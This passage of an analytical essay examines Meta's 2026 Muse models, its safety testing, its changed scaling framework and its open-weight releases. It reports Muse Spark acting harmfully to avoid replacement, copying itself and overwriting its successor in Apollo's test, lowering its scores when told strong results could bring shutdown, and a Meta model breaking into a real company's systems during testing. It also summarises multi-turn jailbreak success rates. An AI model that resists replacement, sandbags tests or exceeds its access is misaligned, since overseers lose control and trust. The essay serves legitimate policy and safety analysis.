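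Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy, while Meta presented it as a pause. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Wang said bigger models were already in development, "with plans to open-source future versions", and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Neither gave a date for an open release or named a test that a model would have to pass first.

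### Chemical and biological tests

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has about 158 pages of tests and results, whereas Llama 4's model card had a few paragraphs without scores. It is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch, although Meta had referred readers to it on launch day. Meta rated the model in three risk areas under its rewritten rules, before and after mitigations. Under those rules, a model is high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario.

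Muse Spark reached that level in chemistry and biology. Meta first tested for knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on questions about practical virology, well above the expert baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had published a year earlier, scored 26.1 per cent, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 41.6 per cent. In another exercise, models had to alter DNA sequences so that the checks that screen orders for dangerous material would miss them. Muse Spark scored 54.1 out of 100.

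Such scores do not show whether a model would help with a real attack. Meta therefore worked with Faculty, an AI company, on 44 tasks that might otherwise stop an attacker, such as making a chemical agent, growing a pathogen or avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70 per cent. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without most of its safety training, and added a prompt to overcome the remaining refusals.

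Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks. The models had no internet access or other tools, so Meta regarded the results as a lower bound. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. The marks are uncertain because experts disagreed about how to design and score some tasks, and nobody tested whether a person could carry out the instructions.

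Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would contribute substantially to a weapons scenario, and rated it high risk. It did so even though the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, which Meta did not name, reached the lower mark on 29 of the 44 tasks, against 30 for Muse Spark. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what attackers already had.

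Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added filters and monitoring to the Meta AI service, then rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Meta AI refused 98 per cent of 501 dangerous prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity test, and 99.4 per cent of prompts in Meta's own test on chemical weapons. When Meta added fixed phrases and disguises designed to defeat refusals, Meta AI still refused more than 92 per cent of the BioTIER prompts under every attack.

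Meta AI was much less robust against an attacker that learned from failed attempts. Meta tested this on 202 harmful requests of many kinds, using an AI attacker that could hold conversations of up to five turns. By the end of the attacks, the attacker had obtained prohibited help from Meta AI's reasoning mode on 52 per cent of the requests. Meta had brought this down from 63 per cent shortly before launch. The test did not include the monitoring that might catch a persistent user, and it was not specific to weapons. But Meta had yet to run adaptive attacks on its chemical and biological refusals, so the 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence for the lower rating than it appears.

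### Hacking and loss of control

Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower for cybersecurity even before mitigations. Under the new framework, a model stays at that level if it gets ten attempts at each simple hacking exercise and solves fewer than 75 per cent of them in every category. Muse Spark solved 79 per cent of one set of 40 exercises and 86.4 per cent of another set of 198, so it must have exceeded 75 per cent in at least one category, which made harder tests necessary.

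Irregular, an outside security company, gave Muse Spark ten scenarios in which it had to break into one computer and move through a network to a final target. It attempted each scenario 20 times and completed none. It often managed the initial reconnaissance but failed to move between machines. It found flaws in real open-source software in 43.5 per cent of cases, compared with 66.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These results are good reasons to doubt that it could run a whole attack alone. However, it solved 19 of Irregular's 27 single-step tests at least once, and Meta acknowledged that reliable help with single steps could matter to an attacker who did the rest by hand.

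The third risk area is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta asked whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research beyond the company's ability to test new models, hide its abilities during tests or evade monitoring. Meta rated these risks moderate or lower, mainly because the model was not capable enough. Muse Spark won a medal in 15.8 per cent of attempts at machine-learning competitions, far below the 60 per cent that Meta treats as a warning sign. When told to complete a hidden task alongside its normal work, it completed both under monitoring in only 8.8 per cent of cases.

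Muse Spark's behaviour was more worrying. In simulated workplaces where a harmful act would serve its goal or prevent its replacement, it acted harmfully 47.7 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested it in a scenario where its developers planned to replace it. When strongly prompted to pursue its assigned goal, it often copied itself to another server and overwrote its successor. Meta argued that the scenarios were artificial and lacked realistic monitoring, so they could reveal little about real use, and that Meta AI did not give the model such freedom to act.

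Apollo also found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, meaning that the model often recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In Meta's own follow-up, awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. On the chemical and biological tests, the model's output mentioned a suspected test in at most 2.1 per cent of cases. But when Meta told the model that strong results could lead to its shutdown, its scores on such tests fell by an average of 3.6 points. Meta acknowledged that it could not rule out that a model might be clever enough to make its results look credible.

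### Danger or business

Meta does not give any test result as the reason for keeping Muse Spark's weights private, either in its risk assessment or in its account of the launch decision. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), its launch-day post on safety, gives no reason. Two days before the launch, Axios reported that Meta would release closed versions first, for both safety and competitive reasons, and open versions later.

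The results would have supported a decision to withhold the weights on safety grounds. Meta lowered the chemical and biological risk with refusals, filters and monitoring. None of these would reliably protect a downloaded copy, and Meta had rated the model high risk without them. Meta also left hostile fine-tuning out of its tests because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Meta called the model safe "given its deployment context" in its launch post.

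That assumption suggests that Meta chose a closed release before it reached its safety conclusion. Meta chose its tests and mitigations for a model used through its own products, and put off a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon until a later deployment required one. It may have rejected an open release earlier on safety grounds, but it published no such decision. Its plan to open future versions is also hard to reconcile with danger being the only reason to keep this one closed, since Wang expected the next models to be bigger. To open those, Meta would have needed better safeguards or a weaker open version.

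The evidence for a business motive is also mostly circumstantial, but Zuckerberg had at least stated one when he spoke of helping competitors. Muse Spark had commercial value because it powered Meta's own products. It was not clearly ahead of its rivals, though. *Life After Llama* noted that it led some health and image-related benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work. A company trying to catch up has reason not to give its rivals a new design. Business therefore probably played a part, while the safety tests provided a reason that Meta did not cite publicly.

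### What changed in the rules

In the same week, Meta replaced the Frontier AI Framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The new framework keeps the three risk levels but changes the tests and actions attached to them.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario: "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
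| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Develop with Mitigations" |
| "Net new" outcome | Nobody can cause it with existing tools | Nobody can cause it with existing tools unless they have general-purpose AI |
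| Loss of control | Not a risk area | A risk area |
| Publication | "Relevant information" in model cards and papers | A preparedness report for each open or closed frontier release |

The new wording for high risk changes little in practice, though it looks like a retreat. The 2025 framework also let Meta release a high-risk model once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Either version would have allowed Meta to release Muse Spark this way.

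The change at the critical level loosens the rules, because Meta no longer has to stop development by default. It may continue while risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase that the table of thresholds does not define. Elsewhere the framework is stricter and requires safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower, whereas the 2025 rules allowed development to resume at high risk. Meta also dropped the rule that only a small number of experts could have access to a critical model, and now promises "heightened access controls".

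Other changes tighten the rules. To "substantially contribute" to an outcome, a model need only be a material factor in it, while to "uniquely enable" it, the model must be an essential controlling factor. A model can be a material factor even if attackers could have used another company's equally capable one. The new "net new" test also stops a catastrophe from dropping off the list just because another company's AI has made it possible.

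The rewritten rules allow two answers to the earlier example of novices attempting a laboratory task. Meta still lets the control group use existing AI models, and by that comparison the new model adds one percentage point of uplift. But Meta could also call a model that raises success from 20 to 45 per cent a material factor and rate it high. It rated Muse Spark high even though a similar open-weight model existed, which is closer to the second, stricter answer.

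Meta also closed the gap that could have exempted a company catching up with its rivals. The new rules apply to a model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in a catastrophic risk area, or that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. Meta added some numbers, including the 75 per cent mark for hacking exercises, though several are only examples that it may revise. In one example, a model would refuse or answer safely on at least 80 per cent of BioTIER prompts but only 40 per cent under typical attacks, so it could fail on more than half of the attacked prompts and still meet the example.

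The loss-of-control rules cover automated AI research and models that behave differently when tested, so Meta's thresholds now cover a form of the deception that Patel had raised. Meta still treats nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI that controls physical machines, as subjects for research and has no thresholds for them.

Meta now names the posts responsible for decisions. The Chief AI Officer approves deployment, and the Director of Alignment and Risk works under that officer. The Chief AI Officer is Wang, who also runs the laboratory that built Muse Spark. A named executive is easier to hold to account than an unnamed leadership team, but Wang has an obvious interest in releasing his laboratory's work. Meta promises to protect employees who report breaches and describes oversight by its board, but it gives outside experts no power to block a release. Meta also says a final decision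 may consider factors beyond the framework, so a moderate rating does not oblige it to publish a model.

### What Meta requires before an open release

The framework's section on testing contains the additions that matter most for Zuckerberg's promise. Meta's 2025 commitment to test mitigations did not cover models meant for external release. The company now says mitigations must withstand attacks that are realistic for the planned release. An attacker of a closed model would send requests through an API and try to defeat the refusals. If Meta plans to release the weights, it must also consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

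If Meta is considering an open release, it promises to train the model further in the relevant dangerous subjects and estimate the most it could do, not just check whether fine-tuning removes refusals. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. For cyber risks, Meta specifically requires tests after fine-tuning. A model with weak skills might pass even without its refusals, but a model like Muse Spark would need some protection that still works once other people have the weights.

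Meta does not say what such a protection would be. It sets no lower risk threshold for open models and no score they must reach after hostile training. Its examples of acceptable refusal rates are of little use here, because an attacker can train a model to stop refusing. Meta does promise to update a preparedness report when it moves a model from closed to open release. To publish Muse Spark's weights under these rules, it would first have had to run the hostile training it left out in April.

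## The return to open weights, August to October 2026

Meta resumed publishing weights on 10 August 2026, four months after it had kept Muse Spark closed. Zuckerberg explained his reasoning the same day in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was running. He mentioned no safety problem that Meta had solved since the pause began, which suggests that the pause had more to do with rebuilding the laboratory than with danger.

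### When to hold a model back

The essay relies on the balance-of-power argument Zuckerberg had made to Patel in 2024, but it also responds to an objection from Mowshowitz, who had pointed out that publishing the best model gives attackers and defenders the same one. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power, so they can get more out of the same model, and that some will also have better models. This is plausible for a large bank facing a criminal gang but less so for a small hospital, and computing power does little to shorten a vaccine trial.

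He was more tentative about biology and chemistry. He wrote that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it pays less than cybercrime. He thought AI laboratories should keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments should control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He added that if harmful examples began to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy".

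This is a later trigger than the one he gave in 2024, when a change in a model's capabilities would have been enough. Waiting for harm can work for a service that the company can alter overnight, but it works badly for published weights because people can keep using the model after it has caused harm.

Zuckerberg accepted that delaying a release is sometimes right. He argued that if American laboratories led by more than a few months, taking longer to deal with new risks might produce safer results, but if the lead were shorter, waiting even a month could hand it to foreign rivals. The case for holding back a model would then depend partly on the size of the lead, which doesn't affect how dangerous the model is. To give defenders a head start without postponing a release, he proposed that laboratories share unfinished versions of new models with the US government and lend it engineers to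 repair critical systems.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg had said superintelligence was a reason for Meta to be careful about what it published. In the essay, he wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories training powerful models "and keeping them for themselves". He still wanted companies to watch AI systems that improve themselves, and to coordinate if one behaved harmfully, but he set no point at which Meta would withhold such a system's weights.

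### The break-in during testing

One of Meta's own models hacked another company days before the essay appeared, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Meta confirmed that the model had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's August 2026 report, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". Zuckerberg did not mention the incident in the essay.

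Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three such incidents across the industry. He asked what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called on governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development.

The break-in is evidence about how well developers can control their models, and it would have been just as worrying if Meta had never published one. It matters for open weights because Meta cannot shut down or retrain a downloaded copy that misbehaves, and most people who run such a copy will have fewer specialists watching it than Meta does.

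According to Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, Zuckerberg addressed safety again in September, saying that companies face major liability if their AI causes harm, that Meta had delayed the rollout of Muse for additional checks, and that it works with outside evaluators. He also said Meta put services for its users ahead of self-improving AI.

The delay shows that Meta will sometimes wait, at least with a product it runs. Liability probably restrains open releases less, since Meta could argue that whoever altered a model was responsible for what the altered version did.

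One critic of the essay, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told the Associated Press that shared access to open-source AI was an important protection against AI-assisted hacking. But he objected to Meta's role in the plan, saying that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

### A role for Meta's board

Zuckerberg also wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to be the "sole decision-maker" on deploying superintelligence. He therefore proposed that Meta's independent board of directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

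This is Meta's board of directors, which is separate from the Oversight Board that rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Zuckerberg chairs the board of directors and controls most of the shareholder votes that elect its members. He acknowledged in the essay that Meta is a founder-controlled company. He added that the heads of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases, and encouraged them to adopt similar structures.

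If the directors must approve the criteria, executives can no longer loosen them alone, which could be a real constraint. Under the April rules, Wang approved deployment as Chief AI Officer while also running the laboratory that built the models. The directors' power of review is harder to judge, because Zuckerberg did not say whether reviews would happen before a release or whether the directors could stop one.

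He wrote that Meta "is implementing" the arrangement but gave no start date. When Meta released its largest open Muse model two months later, it cited its written framework but did not mention the board. The announcement therefore gives no sign that the directors had approved the criteria or examined the release.

### Muse Glimmer comes first

On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model. It has 30 billion weights and can run on a home computer with a single graphics chip, according to the Meta announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*. Meta built it for agents that run continuously on a person's own machine. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard one that allows almost any use, so Glimmer has a better claim to be called "open source" than Llama had.

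It was a weak test of Zuckerberg's promise, since a model of that size was unlikely to be among the most dangerous in existence. Meta announced a harder case at the same time, telling Axios that it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Muse Spark 1.2 was a successor to the model Meta had kept closed in April.

Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) observed that Meta's commitment to open weights had blurred over the previous year as it mixed open releases with proprietary ones. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* found it hard to have deep confidence in Meta's willingness or ability to deliver what the essay described. Meta did deliver on this point, although it took nine weeks.

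### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, but uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them.

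In July 2025 Zuckerberg had questioned whether it was useful to publish models too big for most outsiders to run. That doubt applies less to this model, which can run at home on two expensive desktop machines. Someone who runs it that way can use it without any company being able to see their requests.

Meta gave the model extra safety training before release. The company says in the model card that this was to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). It also recommends that developers add their own guardrails. A downloaded copy lacks the filters and monitoring that Meta had relied on in April, so the company was right to try to build more protection into the model itself.

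The gain may not last once somebody fine-tunes the model. Meta says in its announcement that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but it does not mention testing those safeguards against further training. Meta invites developers to customise Muse Spark Open with TorchTitan, a training program that PyTorch says supports fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers need such tools for legitimate work, but someone could use the same tools to remove the model's refusals.

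Some observers assumed that Muse Spark Open was a version of the newer Muse Spark 1.3 weakened by safety training. Nathan Lambert, who analyses open models in his newsletter Interconnects, thought it was much more likely to be Muse Spark 1.2 with added safety training. If so, the training lowered its score by one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from general benchmarks. That is a small loss for safer behaviour, but it doesn't show how hard the new behaviour is to remove.

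### The thresholds Meta says it met

Meta announced that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, "covering the most severe risks", and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The framework Meta had published in April was called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In the announcement, Meta did not state the thresholds, explain how they compare with the earlier ones, or give the model's risk level before and after mitigations.

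Those levels matter because Muse Spark 1.2 is a later version of the original Muse Spark, which Meta had rated high risk in chemistry and biology before mitigations. The new version's weights would be safe to publish under the same standard only if the model was no longer capable enough to be high risk even after being altered, or if it had a safeguard that outsiders could not easily remove. Alternatively, the standard may have changed.

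If Meta had trained the model further in dangerous subjects and found it too weak to matter, the release would rest on the kind of evidence OpenAI gave for gpt-oss. If Meta had relied on the extra safety training alone, the release would depend on the type of protection that Patel had questioned in 2024 and Zuckerberg had agreed people could remove. The April rules called for hostile training before any open release. Meta does not say in the October announcement whether the newer framework keeps that requirement, or whether anyone did the training.

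Meta put its detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Muse Spark's report had also come late, 20 days after launch. A late report matters less for a closed model, because the company can restrict the service if readers find a mistake. With open weights, outside criticism can change the decision to release only before the weights are published.

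### Stronger Chinese models were already available

The best argument that Muse Spark Open added little danger is that stronger open-weight models were already available. Lambert judged two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, to be stronger, and they had been out for about two and three months. He thought Meta's model performed about as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also Chinese, and better than the older GLM 5.2. Leaving out Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one.

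An attacker who wanted a capable open model therefore already had several to choose from, so withholding Meta's would have made little difference to them. In August, Zuckerberg made a related argument against restricting what individuals can do with AI, "especially if other nations pursue less restrictive paths". He wanted American open models to become the best in the world and opposed banning foreign ones in the meantime.

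General rankings, however, are only a rough guide to danger. A model that trails in coding can still lead in virology, and in April the original Muse Spark scored eight points above Kimi K2.5 on practical virology questions. To show that Muse Spark Open added nothing, Meta would need to compare it with the newer Chinese models on dangerous subjects, with the safeguards removed from all the models. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Meta's April rules, under which a model could count as a material factor in an attack even if another model would have worked equally well.

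Lambert expected Muse Spark Open to spread widely, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. He thought the licence was the main obstacle. Companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, a condition that protects Meta's business rather than the public. Products must also carry the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert expected many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

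### The models Meta kept closed

By the time Muse Spark Open appeared, Meta had two newer generations that it had not opened.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Private at launch, with no decision announced |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Private |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open |

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder came out three days before Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces the model and a larger-scale companion, Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable models. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code. Meta built both models on larger base models than Muse Spark's, and found that Muse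 Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted. Lambert ranked the pair behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

Wang explained the split to Bloomberg. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), he said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. "Security" may mean protecting the public from misuse, or protecting Meta's technology from competitors. "Performance" is not a danger, and sounds more like a commercial reason. Neither reason amounts to a finding that Muse Wonder had crossed a risk threshold.

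Wang's practice also differs from Zuckerberg's 2024 promise. Zuckerberg had said Meta would withhold a model because of what it could do, whereas Wang described withholding a model because it is Meta's best. A model loses that status when Meta builds a better one, but it doesn't become any less dangerous. If Meta follows this practice alone, it could release Muse Wonder's weights once a successor arrives, so any fixed limit on which models Meta releases would have to come from the framework.

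There is a safety case for withholding the strongest model's weights for a while, because defenders then have access to a better model than attackers can download. Zuckerberg's own argument had always depended on defenders having that advantage. Withholding the weights fits less well with his essay's warning about laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves, although Meta does sell access to Muse Wonder.

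Meta's attitude to competitors had changed as well. In 2025 Zuckerberg worried that publishing large models would mostly help them. Wang now expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed this, because he wanted open AI development to be centred in the United States. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, considered it more important that an accelerationist had caught up with the leaders. Meta was now strong enough that an agreement to slow AI development would fail if it did not comply.

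### Who besides Meta can enforce the line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law that bears most directly on Meta's promises. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about complying with their framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for Meta, which spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

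SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. Meta could therefore break the law by ignoring its own rules, but it could legally loosen them if it published and explained the change.

Muse Spark Open may not count as a frontier model under the law, which limits that term to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that basic training takes six operations per active weight per token of training data. With 42 billion active weights, Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, ten times what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and Meta gives no figure for it in the announcement, but the model could well fall short. In that case, SB 53 would not require a risk summary for this release, however capable the model was.

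The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. By the same estimate, Muse Spark Open would reach that threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Developers of such models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

Kitson suggested that Meta's open release suited the Act, because Article 53 exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. Muse Glimmer may qualify, but Muse Spark Open is doubtful because the exemption requires a free and open licence and Meta's licence restricts larger companies. As Constantin pointed out, the exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, so a model above the limit has all the duties whatever its licence.

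Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these rules, but it must still obey the Act. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, far more than California can. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model. Such an order could stop Meta and its hosting partners from offering Muse Spark Open's weights in Europe, but it would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.
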